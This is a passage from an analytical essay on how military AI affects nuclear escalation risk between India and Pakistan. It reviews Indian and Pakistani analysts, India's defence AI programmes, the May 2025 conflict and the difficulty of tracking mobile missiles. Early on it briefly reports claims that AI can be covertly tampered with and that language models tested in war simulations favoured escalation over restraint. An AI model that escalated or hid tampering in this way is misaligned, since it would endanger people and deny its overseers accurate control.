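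Treating conventional war differently causes another difficulty, because it assumes that commanders can tell conventional operations from nuclear ones. Patil and Rawat's first pathway to escalation, entanglement, begins when commanders can't make that distinction. The target of an ambiguous conventional or cyber attack may expect an attack on its nuclear command system, stop trying to calm the crisis and start retaliating in kind. The target also has a reason to acquire counterforce weapons of its own. Patil and Rawat argue that AI makes this worse, because a command system that relied on AI might go to a higher alert after an attack and favour a large nuclear response, leaving little room for a limited one.

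Another pathway is a fault in the system itself. A cyberattack could make an AI model malfunction and, if nobody contained the damage, lead to an accidental launch. Officers would also have to decide how to respond to an attack that had disabled part of nuclear command without causing physical destruction. The model might also encounter a situation that its training did not cover. The last pathway is disinformation, which several Pakistani authors also fear. Patil and Rawat add that deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, video or audio, could make people doubt genuine official statements.

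Patil and Rawat list four technical faults that they think make AI unsafe in these roles:

- AI can hallucinate, meaning that it produces confident but false answers, especially when it has little good data to learn from.
- Its reasoning is opaque, as Nazir and Imtiaz also warned, which gives users little basis for trusting it.
- Attackers can tamper with its data or training, and it may go on working for some time without any sign of trouble.
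- It may be misaligned with human thinking and choose escalation where a person would show restraint.

Opacity and tampering are problems for almost any machine-learning system, including one that only looks for missile launchers in photographs. Such a system can also be confidently wrong, but "hallucination" usually refers to a fault of models that generate text or images. The misalignment claim has the narrowest support. Patil and Rawat write of AI's "inherent tendency" to favour escalation, citing a 2024 study in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models make military and diplomatic decisions. Like the simulation that Nazir and Imtiaz cite, that study provides little evidence about radar software, and the models it tested are now old.

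### What they expect India to do

In 2025 Patil and Rawat saw no prospect of automation in India's NC3 in the short to medium term, mainly because of political and military priorities and limited resources. They added that India's defence AI industry was still young. Their brief had earlier distinguished automation from autonomy, and this forecast mentions only automation. They probably meant it to cover AI more generally, but taken literally, it does not rule out software that interprets warning data and advises a commander.

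They repeated the forecast in the ORF article of April 2026 but changed their reasoning. Their main reason was now the primacy of political control over nuclear weapons. They still cited the youth of the AI industry but no longer mentioned limited resources. The new main reason is stronger, since a bigger budget would not make a prime minister more willing to hand over the decision. However, political control only settles who gives the order, and a government could still use AI in the sensors and assessments that the prime minister relies on.

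The article's recommendations for India also go further than those in the 2025 brief. Patil and Rawat write that India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity" when armies in Ukraine and West Asia are adopting AI so quickly and other nuclear-armed states are changing their positions on it. They want India to respond with more agility and to upgrade its NC3 to make it more resilient and preserve a credible second-strike capability.

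These requests are compatible with "suggestion, not action", since an NC3 upgrade could consist of backup communication links and protected command posts, with no AI. But the article does not specify what the upgrade should include, and "agility" could mean many things. Patil and Rawat also infer that India's approach is responsible and norm-driven because it has no concrete plans to put AI into its nuclear systems. This is weak evidence of a norm, because a government that was short of engineers, or waiting to see what China did, could also have no such plans.

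### Sethi's four pathways

Manpreet Sethi leads the nuclear security project at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (CAPSS) in New Delhi. In January 2026 she set out four ways AI can weaken deterrence. She worries less than Patil and Rawat about AI inside nuclear command and more about the systems around it, such as intelligence gathering and target identification. She argues that even when a person makes the final decision, these systems influence it by gathering and interpreting the data.

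Sethi begins with the survivability of second-strike forces. She argues, much as the Pakistani analyst Saima Aman Sial did in 2020, that AI could make mobile missiles, perhaps even submarines, easier to find, and that a country that fears losing them may keep them on high alert. Sethi adds that such a country might also build weapons to escape detection, and gives the example of Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to evade American defences. She does not apply this reasoning to India's own weapons.

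Sethi also worries about the command system, which must give a nuclear state confidence that its weapons will work when leaders order it and that nobody can use them without authority. She fears that an enemy could break the encryption that protects launch codes and messages, then read or forge orders. She attributes this danger to "AI advances in quantum computing", but quantum computers are a separate technology and would threaten some kinds of encryption even if AI made no further progress. AI is more directly relevant to her other examples, which are cyberattacks that steal information about nuclear forces and a deepfake of a leader making a nuclear threat. She thinks that merely expecting one of these attacks could raise the risk of escalation.

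Sethi thinks faster analysis by AI could give leaders a fuller picture earlier and leave them longer to think, but the same speed lets armed forces strike sooner, which puts pressure on leaders to respond quickly. She cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy chose a naval blockade because it gave both governments time to reach a political settlement. She doubts that a machine would handle such a crisis well, since no two crises are alike and ending one takes creativity and a feel for the other side. Her example shows the value of delay, but that confrontation lasted days, and India and Pakistan may not have that long if missiles are already in the air.

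In the fourth pathway, a country that thinks its rival has much better AI may adopt a posture of early nuclear use to compensate, while a country that thinks it is ahead may become too confident in its own systems. Her "AI have-nots" that turn to early nuclear use closely resemble Pakistan as Pakistani analysts describe it, although she names neither Pakistan nor India in her four pathways.

Sethi does not think deterrence is about to collapse. Like other critics of counterforce, she argues that the chance of retaliation from a few surviving weapons should deter an attacker, however good its AI. This gives India a strong reason not to attack, but it reassures Pakistan less, because Pakistan also has to believe that Indian leaders see the risk clearly. Sethi's own fourth pathway describes leaders whom technology has made overconfident. The two parts of her argument are consistent only if governments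 understand the limits of their AI, which is why she devotes the rest of the brief to safeguards. She would consider banning AI from generating policy options at all, which goes further than Patil and Rawat's rule.

### What India wanted from AI in 2020

The two Indian chapters in Topychkanov's volume are now mainly of historical interest. Roy wrote that India was interested in AI for both nuclear and conventional weapons but would adopt it slowly, because its procurement procedures were risk-averse and officials saw machine learning as a way to improve existing equipment. She thought putting machine learning into the most critical systems would take many years and probably "another revolution in AI". Topychkanov added that poor funding and inefficient state industries had slowed both India and Pakistan.

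Most of the uses Roy described were ordinary military ones, such as reconnaissance drones, aircraft maintenance, logistics, war games and cyber defence. India's main government laboratory for military AI, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, was developing a system to filter and combine battlefield data for commanders. The centre had worked on AI for strategic systems for about two decades, but neither Roy nor the volume's other Indian author named a product directly linked to nuclear forces. In June 2018, a defence ministry task force had recommended that India become a significant power in defence AI in several fields, including nuclear warfare, but the published recommendation did not specify what AI would do there.

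Roy illustrated the risk with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another in ways nobody had expected and stocks briefly lost about $1 trillion in value. She feared that autonomous weapons might react to one another in the same way on a battlefield. She also recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false.

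Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired Indian rear admiral, was more interested in new weapons. He wanted "robotic sentinels", armed machines that could detect and stop intruders along India's long borders at less risk to its soldiers. Topychkanov objected that in a disputed area the other side might see the machines as preparation for an attack, and that a false alarm could start an exchange of fire with no time to check the data.

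Kulshrestha also predicted that swarms of small drones carrying new explosives could soon do as much damage as an early atomic bomb, without the radiation. His figures for the power of these explosives range from twice to about a hundred times that of existing ones. Even at a hundred times the power, a swarm would need to carry about 150 tonnes of them to match the Hiroshima bomb, which released energy equal to about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. His more modest claim that conventional weapons are taking over tasks that once needed nuclear ones has held up better.

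### India's programmes since then

India set up two bodies for military AI in 2019. The defence minister chairs the Defence AI Council, which provides guidance, and the ministry's top official for defence production heads the Defence AI Project Agency, which helps defence organisations adopt AI, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022). Mondaq (2026) reported that by March 2026 the armed services had more than 75 active AI projects, including an ocean surveillance system called TRIDENT-SAMUDRA. It also described a parliamentary committee's finding that state laboratories and companies were researching lethal autonomous weapons, AI-powered missiles, command and control, and underwater vehicles that can detect and classify targets.

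Most recently, the joint headquarters of the three armed services signed an agreement with Sarvam, an Indian AI company. IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) lists decision support, target acquisition and data fusion among the ministry's priorities, with people keeping oversight of operational decisions. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026) reports that the pact runs for five years. All three services will use the same underlying models, including a large language model, and can share lessons from their projects. The pact also covers joint organisations under the headquarters. The announcement does not mention the Strategic Forces Command, which handles nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether the pact includes nuclear uses.

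India's main safeguard is a framework called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, which the country's top military officer launched in October 2024. It has five principles:

1. reliability and robustness
2. safety and security
3. transparency
4. fairness
5. privacy

The five do not include human control. India addresses that separately in its *UNSG Submission*, a paper for the United Nations on military AI in general, which calls human judgement and oversight "essential" but does not mention nuclear weapons. The paper also asks governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, a position that suits a country trying to catch up.

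The framework has no legal force. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, found that India relies on the internal practices of its defence organisations, with no explicit, enforceable rules and no penalties for ignoring the principles. She also found that these organisations build AI separately, with too little money, too few skilled people and hardware that could be out of date on delivery.

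Gowri, a researcher at the same New Delhi centre as Sethi, does not treat human control as permanent. She describes people first checking what the software produces, later supervising it and stepping in when necessary, and finally leaving it to run almost alone. She recommends keeping a human in the loop "initially before obtaining autonomy". She is writing about defence AI in general and does not suggest applying this to a nuclear launch. Still, she sees an advisory role for AI as only the first stage, while Patil and Rawat see it as a lasting rule. Serving officers have stayed closer to Patil and Rawat's view. Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal, a deputy chief of the army staff, called in February 2026 for "institutionalised human control", with clearly defined functions in which AI may assist and recommend, according to Rediff's *AI in Defence*.

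### Will the restraint last?

If India has kept AI out of nuclear command because it could not afford the technology, the restraint should weaken as money becomes available. PRS, an Indian legislative research group, calculated that India's defence spending fell from 2.3 per cent of GDP in 2014–15 to 2.0 per cent in 2026–27. But defence spending on equipment and other long-term assets rose over the same period from about 946 billion rupees to 2.19 trillion, without adjusting for inflation, according to the Press Information Bureau.

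AI software is also cheap by comparison. In April 2026 Sarvam and other Indian firms were negotiating with the defence ministry over a military AI centre worth 3 billion rupees, about 0.14 per cent of one year's capital spending on defence, according to Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026). Skilled people, good data and modern hardware are harder to obtain, and Gowri's complaints suggest that these are the main constraint. The Sarvam pact is an attempt to bring in some of those skills from private industry. Roy's other condition has arguably been met as well, since the large language models that India now wants for its forces came into wide use after she wrote.

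Political control is the better reason to expect Indian leaders to keep the launch decision. India's position on using AI for warning and advice is less settled, and the two-rival argument weakens the case for restraint there. If India must keep pace with China, a Chinese decision to use AI more heavily in nuclear command would press India to follow, even if Pakistan had done nothing. Patil and Rawat's call for agility in response to other states' doctrines already suggests this kind of response.

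The more immediate difficulty for the Indian case is outside nuclear command. In the same 2025 brief where they forecast no automation of NC3, Patil and Rawat report that India is integrating its nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities. It is combining precision weapons with airborne sensors and with satellites that identify and track targets. They expect the people and procedures that manage India's nuclear forces to take on weapons with both nuclear and non-nuclear roles, and warn that this will create pressures and require new training to prevent accidents.

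India has since moved to buy more of these components. In February 2026 its defence acquisition council gave initial approval to missiles for accurate strikes deep in enemy territory and to high-altitude airships for continuous surveillance, according to Vayu Aerospace's *DAC clears Rs 3.60 lakh crore proposals*. Initial approval is well short of delivery, and both systems would be useful against China, but they are also the kind of equipment that Sial feared in 2020. It is disputed whether India could use such equipment to disarm Pakistan. Following "suggestion, not action" perfectly, with a human approving every launch, would not by itself resolve Sial's fear.

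## A third view: the danger lies in conventional fighting, and what May 2025 shows

Some analysts, mostly based outside the region, see the main danger in the AI that India and Pakistan put into their conventional forces. They worry about the air defences, drones and targeting software that commanders would use in the first hours of a conventional conflict, and about how leaders with nuclear weapons would interpret the results. Their argument can be compared with the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, in which the Indian Army says it used AI.

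### Sahar Khan's five mechanisms

Sahar Khan gives the most detailed version of this view in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* (2026). Khan is an independent analyst and former deputy director of the South Asia programme at the Stimson Center in Washington.

She first argues that automated air defences and AI-assisted targeting shorten the time a force needs to detect something, identify it, decide and act. In a fast exchange across the border, a commander might have only seconds to check whether a threat was real.

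Her second mechanism is automation bias, since a commander with so little time is likely to trust the machine. A misread radar track, a faked signal or a swarm of drones could put a false picture on the screen. If the force retaliated before anyone had checked, the fighting might escalate before political leaders could intervene. This danger depends heavily on the first mechanism, because automation bias would do less harm if officers had an hour to look again.

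Her third mechanism, the fear of being tracked, extends Saima Aman Sial's argument about nuclear launchers to air bases, command centres and conventional missile units. Leaders who thought an enemy was watching their command system might also escalate quickly. AI could therefore raise the nuclear risk even if it never found a hidden nuclear launcher. The argument is weaker for air bases, whose locations India and Pakistan already know, than for mobile air-defence batteries and missile units.

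Drones of uncertain origin are another danger. Both countries are adding AI to drones for navigation, targeting and coordination in swarms. Investigators can often identify a drone's model, since India has flown Israeli Herons and Pakistan has flown Turkish TB2s and Chinese CH-4s. They may still not know who launched the drone or from where, especially if armed groups are also involved. Khan thinks that routine drone incidents on the border have already made retaliation easier. In a crisis, one country could blame the other for a drone that someone else had sent, while automated air defences were already responding.

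AI could speed up the search for software flaws and make false signals more convincing. Like Patil and Rawat, Khan fears that leaders could mistake a cyberattack on a shared network for an attack on nuclear command. Leaders who suspected that someone had altered their warning data might act at once for fear of being unable to later.

Khan argues mainly from the general properties of these technologies and offers few recorded cases. She has better evidence that both forces are moving in this direction. In February 2026 the Pakistan Air Force completed Golden Eagle, an exercise focused on AI-enabled operations over linked networks. It combined cyber, space and electronic warfare, and crewed aircraft worked with strike drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area while searching for a target. The air force described the setting as "highly contested, congested and degraded", but it had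 chosen those conditions. The exercise shows how Pakistan wants to fight, but not how well its software would work against India.

### From rivalry to nuclear use

In his own chapter of the 2020 SIPRI volume, Topychkanov asked what AI would do at each stage of a conflict. He used an escalation ladder, a standard device in nuclear strategy that ranks the stages of a conflict by severity.

| Step | What the two sides do | What AI could do |
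|---|---|---|
| Disagreement and rivalry | Manoeuvre and send military signals | Help leaders assess the other side's actions; deploying autonomous weapons could also serve as a signal |
| "Hot" warfare | Carry out covert operations or limited strikes | Support those operations with surveillance; armed drones play a key part in attacks |
| Conventional war | Mobilise forces and order a precautionary nuclear alert | Continue in surveillance and attack, while both sides rely more on nuclear early warning and command systems |
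| Major conventional war | Mobilise fully, bomb military targets and order a full nuclear alert | Same as in conventional war |
| Nuclear use | Anything from a demonstration shot to all-out strikes | Operate in early warning, missile defence, nuclear command and any autonomous parts of the arsenal |

On this account, AI is already used in surveillance and drones before either side orders a nuclear alert. In 2020, Topychkanov gave AI only a supporting role. He thought it could help each country read the other's actions correctly by interpreting satellite images. He singled out the dangers of false alarms and of autonomous vehicles that could carry conventional or nuclear weapons. If one country deployed such vehicles, its neighbour might fear a surprise nuclear attack.

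He warned that a South Asian crisis might not follow the steps in order, and the 2025 conflict did not. Both countries attacked military targets from the air, which he places at the stage of major conventional war, but neither launched a ground offensive or announced a nuclear alert.

In June 2025, a few weeks after the fighting, SIPRI published *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer. The paper concentrates on two uses of AI outside nuclear forces. One is decision support, which it divides into software that describes a situation, software that predicts what will happen and software that recommends a response. Even software that only describes a situation can push an officer towards escalation through what it shows at the top of the screen. Prediction works well when physics determines the answer, such as where a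 missile will land, but poorly when the answer depends on someone's intentions. For example, a program might correctly report that a Pakistani missile unit had left its base, but be much less reliable about whether the unit was hiding or preparing to fire, which is what an Indian commander would mainly need to know.

The other use of AI is autonomy in conventional weapons that could destroy nuclear forces. Chernavskikh and Palayer think small and less varied arsenals, including India's and Pakistan's, may become more vulnerable, though an attacker would still need many weapons. They expect less danger where a country stores warheads apart from launchers or promises not to use nuclear weapons first, because that country would take longer to launch. This is only partly reassuring in South Asia, because Pakistan has made no such promise and India appears to be giving up separate storage for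 some of its weapons.

They also cite Ukraine, which has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. In 2024 Russia added drones to the kinds of attack that could lead it to use nuclear weapons, though it has not used any so far. Conventional attacks on nuclear forces can evidently contribute to a more threatening doctrine without causing a nuclear war. But Pakistan is much less able to withstand such losses than Russia, which has thousands of warheads and could lose several bombers without fearing for its deterrent.

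### The four days

In *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, Kimball and Liang (2025) call the May 2025 conflict the worst direct violence between the two countries since the 1999 Kargil War. In *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) considers it the most severe confrontation since 1971. The sequence below mainly follows Christopher Clary's account in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025).

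- 22 April: Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blames Pakistan, which denies involvement.
- 7 May: Shortly after midnight, India strikes nine sites that it links to terrorist groups, partly with cruise missiles. Pakistan apparently shoots down several Indian aircraft.
- Night of 7–8 May: Pakistan sends drones and missiles against 15 places in India, by India's count. Pakistan denies it.
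- 8 May: India attacks Pakistani air-defence radars with Harpy and Harop loitering munitions.
- Night of 8–9 May: Drones fly in both directions again. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* puts the number of Indian locations attacked at 36.
- 9 May: US officials receive what CNN calls "alarming intelligence", and Vice President JD Vance telephones India's prime minister, Narendra Modi.
- Night of 9–10 May: India widens its strikes, and Pakistan fires conventionally armed Fatah-I and Fatah-II ballistic missiles.
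- 10 May: Reports spread that Pakistan's National Command Authority will meet, which the defence minister later denies. The two armies agree a ceasefire over their hotline, and it takes effect that evening.

In May 2025, for the first time, India used cruise missiles on Pakistan, Pakistan used conventional ballistic missiles on India, and each attacked the other with drones. Yet Clary found less open nuclear signalling than in many of their earlier crises.

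The public may never have seen the most worrying signal. The American alarm on 9 May came before that night's heavy strikes and the reports about the National Command Authority, so neither can have caused it. Clary suggests that US intelligence might have seen Pakistan preparing to fire conventional ballistic missiles or detected a change in the readiness of its nuclear stockpile. He has no direct evidence for either. If the second guess is right, Pakistan raised its nuclear readiness without announcing it, as Sial had feared, though AI need not have been the reason.

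The conflict only partly supports Khan's concern about speed. India waited 15 days after the Pahalgam attack before striking, and after that each round usually followed the last within a day. Crews facing incoming drones had very little time, but political leaders had hours between rounds. McClafferty, who interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from both countries, lists shorter decision times among the reasons this crisis was more volatile than earlier ones. She still concludes that escalation was mainly deliberate.

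### Where the two sides used AI

Most of the public evidence about Indian AI in the conflict comes from Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who ran the army's information systems at the time and briefed reporters in October 2025. According to The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets*, the army combined live data from drones, radars, satellites and other sensors on a single screen. It also had a model built from 26 years of records on Pakistani equipment, including radio emissions, past movements and the units that used each piece. The software used these to estimate where a gun or missile unit would be along the border.

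ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* adds that the army brought together 23 applications, and that AI shortened the "kill chain", the series of steps between finding a target and hitting it. A weather program helped gunners aim long-range artillery. Sahni said that humans stayed in the loop throughout.

His accuracy figure has been reported more widely than the details behind it. ThePrint gave it as 94 per cent, while Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) gave it as "over 90 per cent" in a discussion of how Pakistani sensors were tracked. In both cases the number describes how well the software located equipment, so Nazir and Imtiaz's inference about mistaken strikes does not follow from it. If the software misplaces a gun but a drone operator checks the location before anyone fires, the army loses some time but hits nothing by mistake. No published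 test supports the figure either. Sahni gave a more modest description in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says*, saying that AI helped to review intelligence and decide where to send resources.

The Tribune also reported that the army modified its application for collating electronic intelligence "in record time" during the operation. Sahni presented this as an achievement, and it may have been one, but it also means that commanders relied on software that its makers had changed during the conflict and could hardly have tested for long.

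None of this shows that AI caused the escalation. The most politically important strikes hit places that India could have found without it. Two of the targets on 7 May, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, had been linked to anti-India groups for decades. The army apparently handled the seven sites nearer Kashmir, so its software may have helped there, but those were also chosen sites rather than moving launchers. AI probably contributed more to the artillery fighting in Kashmir, which killed more than 50 people but was a familiar kind of violence. Showing that AI drove the escalation would require identifying a decision that leaders made because of a program's output, and no public account does so.

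The evidence on air defence is thinner. India reported several hundred drone attacks by 9 May, and the Indian press reported that most of the drones were cheap and may have served to clutter radars and expose air-defence sites. Khan expects automation bias to do harm in this kind of confusion. India's defences seem to have coped, but it is unclear from Clary's account how much AI contributed. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau says the Indian Air Force jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences and completed its mission in 23 minutes, and offers this as proof of India's "technological edge". But jamming does not require AI, and the government's assessment of its own technology is unreliable when it is celebrating a victory.

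Pakistan's military has attributed its success against Indian aircraft to its understanding of the electromagnetic environment and to better awareness of the battle. Some outside observers suspect it had linked ground and airborne sensors closely with its fighters. That would be sensor fusion, which does not require machine learning, and it would not confirm Mirza and Mujahid's claim that Pakistan used cognitive electronic warfare.

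Saima Afzal, a doctoral researcher at a German university, compares the May 2025 conflict with the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran. In Asia Times she writes that AI-enabled systems helped the attackers strike thousands of targets within days, which would have taken months in earlier campaigns. She fears that an India-Pakistan crisis at that pace would leave leaders no room to pause. India did nothing comparable in 2025. It struck nine sites on the first night and then mostly air-defence radars until the last night, and it chose this pace to limit the fighting. Iran, unlike Pakistan, also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Iran war is therefore better evidence of what rich militaries can do with targeting software than of what India would dare to do to Pakistan. Pakistani planners could still reasonably worry about what such software can do.

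### Strikes near nuclear sites

Two Indian strikes support the third view better than anything known about software. On the last night of the fighting, India hit Nur Khan air base, close to Islamabad. According to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, the base is just over a mile from the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Clary told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India intended. Pakistan's foreign minister said the attack left his country no option but to retaliate.

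The other case, at Kirana Hills, came to light much later. The hills, near the air base at Sargodha, have long been associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme, and in May 2025 an Indian air marshal denied that India had targeted them. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer during the conflict, offered an explanation for reports that something had hit the hills. *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports his account that India sent a loitering munition to find radars around Sargodha, and that it found none, ran low on fuel and came down on the hills, about 10 kilometres to the north.

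His account is partly a reconstruction. NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026) reports only that the weapon was "likely" a Harop. In IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026), Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian major general, said that whatever India intended, the hills were hit "very, very accurately". The story also does not establish that the munition damaged a nuclear facility.

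If Chauhan is right, a weapon searching for its own target came down near a sensitive nuclear site without anyone deciding to send it there. A munition that homes in on radar signals does not need machine learning, so this is evidence about loitering weapons in general. But both countries are buying more of these weapons and adding AI to them. Pakistan could not have known about the fuel. KP Fabian, a former Indian diplomat, told IANS that Pakistan might have taken the drone's movement for a deliberate plan to attack the hills. He thought Indian military spokesmen were hinting that this fear led Pakistan to ask for a ceasefire. An Indian officer who believed that might conclude from an accident that frightening Pakistan about its nuclear weapons works, which would be dangerous.

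### Denials and fabricated reports

Khan's argument about drones assumes that the victim may not know who sent them. India had no doubt that Pakistan had sent the drones that arrived on the night of 7 May 2025. But Pakistan's military spokesmen denied the attack, so the Pakistani public saw India's retaliation the next morning as fresh aggression. According to Clary, some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government should have hit back the night before, when it apparently already had. An official denial, with no AI involved, had misled well-connected people and made them want more escalation.

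Fabricated news added to the confusion. Clary describes the false reporting as exceptional in both traditional and social media. One article he cites from the Indian news site Scroll lists five fake stories that Indian television ran, including the fall of Islamabad and an attack on Karachi. He also thinks a Pakistani claim that several Indian missiles had fallen short and landed near Amritsar, in India, was fictitious. The fabrication most clearly about nuclear weapons was the fake audio, reported by Nazir and Imtiaz, of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. There is no public evidence that this recording, or any other fabricated image, video or audio, reached the leaders of either country and changed a decision. Governments rarely disclose such things, so it could have happened.

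Sial has also blamed manipulated information for escalation in the 2019 crisis. It may have hardened public opinion, but India carried out its air strike near Balakot in response to a real attack, the Pulwama bombing of 14 February, which killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops. Evidence from both crises suggests that fabricated media made it harder for the public to know what was happening, but that real attacks and official statements had more influence on events.

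### Control or luck?

Indian officials regard May 2025 as proof that they can punish Pakistan with conventional weapons without starting a nuclear war. Military leaders say an "escalation control mechanism" guided their choice of targets, and Modi called the response a "new normal", a phrase Pakistan rejects. Pakistani officials say their restrained counterstrikes restored deterrence and denied India the freedom to strike that it claims to have won. The two sides disagree about who prevailed, but both assume that leaders had control over escalation.

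Clary partly agrees. He found that both sides tried to calibrate their attacks, with some success, but that each was sometimes surprised by the other and probably mistook some replies for escalation. The Indian commentator Sushant Singh is more worried. In Global Southasia's *Southasia remains the world's likeliest nuclear flashpoint* (2026), he compares the Kirana Hills impact with an incident in the Cuban missile crisis, when American ships dropped small explosive charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. He also says that Indian commanders had full discretion once the campaign began and that the hotline between the two armies reportedly failed at critical moments. These failures show how easily the two sides could lose contact, but they do not confirm Khan's fifth mechanism, because Singh does not attribute them to a cyberattack.

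There is also reason to doubt that the two governments managed the crisis without outside help. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) concedes that President Trump "had a point" when he credited American efforts with stopping the fighting, although India rejects any suggestion of mediation. Afzal credits a combination of restraint, private channels and outside mediators.

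Control and luck probably both played a part. Leaders chose to order limited attacks, but they did not control where a munition came down when it ran out of fuel, or what Pakistani officers thought when it did. One conflict that stayed conventional cannot show how likely the next is to stay conventional, because even a crisis with a one-in-ten chance of nuclear use would usually end without it.

India's and Pakistan's conflicting claims of success may raise that chance. One of the experts McClafferty interviewed called the mismatch between them "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis, because it encourages both sides to accept more risk. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz 2026) also examines what the competing narratives imply for the next confrontation. Commanders on both sides are likely to enter that crisis with more confidence that they can keep the fighting limited, and with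 more AI than they had in 2025. In October 2025 Sahni said the Indian army expected to have its own large language model working in about six months, and Pakistan held Golden Eagle the following February.

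## Could AI let India find and destroy Pakistan's missiles?

Saima Aman Sial and other Pakistani analysts fear that AI could reveal where Pakistan hides its missiles. Most Indian analysts answer that no technology would let India destroy enough of them to escape retaliation. Much of this disagreement is technical, and the public evidence suggests that AI would help India find some launchers, especially near their bases, but would not by itself let India track and hit nearly all of them once they had dispersed.

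### Five steps from search to strike

Heavy trucks carry, raise and fire Pakistan's land-based missiles. To destroy one of these launchers, India would have to complete five steps.

| Step | What AI could add | What else India would need |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a possible launcher | Search images and radar data faster than analysts can, and flag changes | A sensor pointed at the right place, and radar for night or cloud |
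| Identify it | Compare it with known launchers and with intercepted radio signals | Sharp images, and examples of real launchers and decoys to learn from |
| Keep track of it | Match separate sightings of one vehicle and predict its route | Short gaps between observations, and drones that survive air defences |
| Strike before it moves | Choose a weapon and update its aim | A missile ready and within range, with a short flight time |
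| Confirm the result | Compare images from before and after | Another look at the site, soon enough to fire again |

A launcher survives if any one step fails. If each step worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, India would complete all five only 77 per cent of the time. To complete all five 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to work 99 per cent of the time.

AI helps most with detection and identification, where there are usually too many images and too few analysts. India's satellite images have also improved. According to Clary and Narang, India's best satellite camera in 2003 had a resolution of about 6 metres, which was almost useless for finding vehicles. By 2018 India had at least six satellites with a resolution of 1 metre or better, and two radar satellites that worked at night and through cloud. A 1-metre image can show whether a launcher is parked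 at a known site.

India can also buy commercial images. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that 21 satellites owned by the company Planet photograph a given place six times a day on average, at half-metre resolution. Planet plans to raise this to as many as 30 times a day. If the visits were evenly spaced, the gaps between them would be four hours at six visits a day and 48 minutes at 30. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could cover 32 km in 48 minutes. The cameras also capture little at night or through cloud. Even if software analysed every picture instantly, it could not show where the launcher had gone between pictures.

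Specialists disagree about how much gaps between satellite passes matter. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses a claim that passes every 24 minutes, combined with drones and other sensors, would be enough to track mobile launchers in real time. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a sample grant proposal, contains the opposite view, that gaps of tens of minutes would repeatedly let launchers move tens of kilometres unseen.

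The best technical evidence favours the sceptics, at least for satellites. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald simulated radar satellites tracking mobile launchers. Tracking required at least 50 satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total, and cheap countermeasures could defeat it. India budgets roughly $25 billion a year for all defence equipment and other long-term defence assets, so the satellites would take up that entire budget for about a decade. They may become cheaper, but the countermeasures would still be available.

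Li (2007) expressed similar doubts about a proposed American radar system in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*. But Li did not think China's missiles were certain to survive, because the United States had enough warheads to attack large areas without knowing exactly where each missile was. India does not have that many warheads. Some scholars of US intelligence think the sceptics exaggerate, since the United States spent heavily on finding submarines and mobile missiles and had successes.

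The Lowy Institute says Pakistan is more exposed than China partly because it is much smaller. Size matters more for drones than for satellites in low orbit, which spend most of their time over other countries anyway. In 2003 India's drones could fly at most 300 km, too short a range to reach western Pakistan, but by 2018 India had Israeli Herons with a range of 1,000 km. Clary and Narang describe how one drone could circle over a suspected storage site, detect moving vehicles by radar, and follow any launcher that came out.

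That drone would have to survive over Pakistan for hours, within reach of fighters and Chinese-made missiles. India could attack Pakistani air-defence radars first, as it did in May 2025, but the attack would warn Pakistan to move its launchers. India's proposed high-altitude airships could watch from its own side of the border, but they would see only part of Pakistan.

India's ability to strike what it finds has improved faster. Clary and Narang report that India was advertising a version of the BrahMos cruise missile with a range of 800 km. India is also trying to connect its sensors and weapons more closely. South Asian Voices (2026) counts major upgrades to the Su-30MKI fighter fleet, which the defence ministry announced in December 2024, as part of India's attempt to build AI into its surveillance. AI could shorten the time between a sighting and an order to fire, but not the missile's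 flight. A subsonic cruise missile at 900 km/h takes 20 minutes to travel 300 km, and in that time a launcher could drive 13 km. BrahMos is several times faster, so a launcher would have much less time to escape.

### Why Clary and Narang think India is tempted

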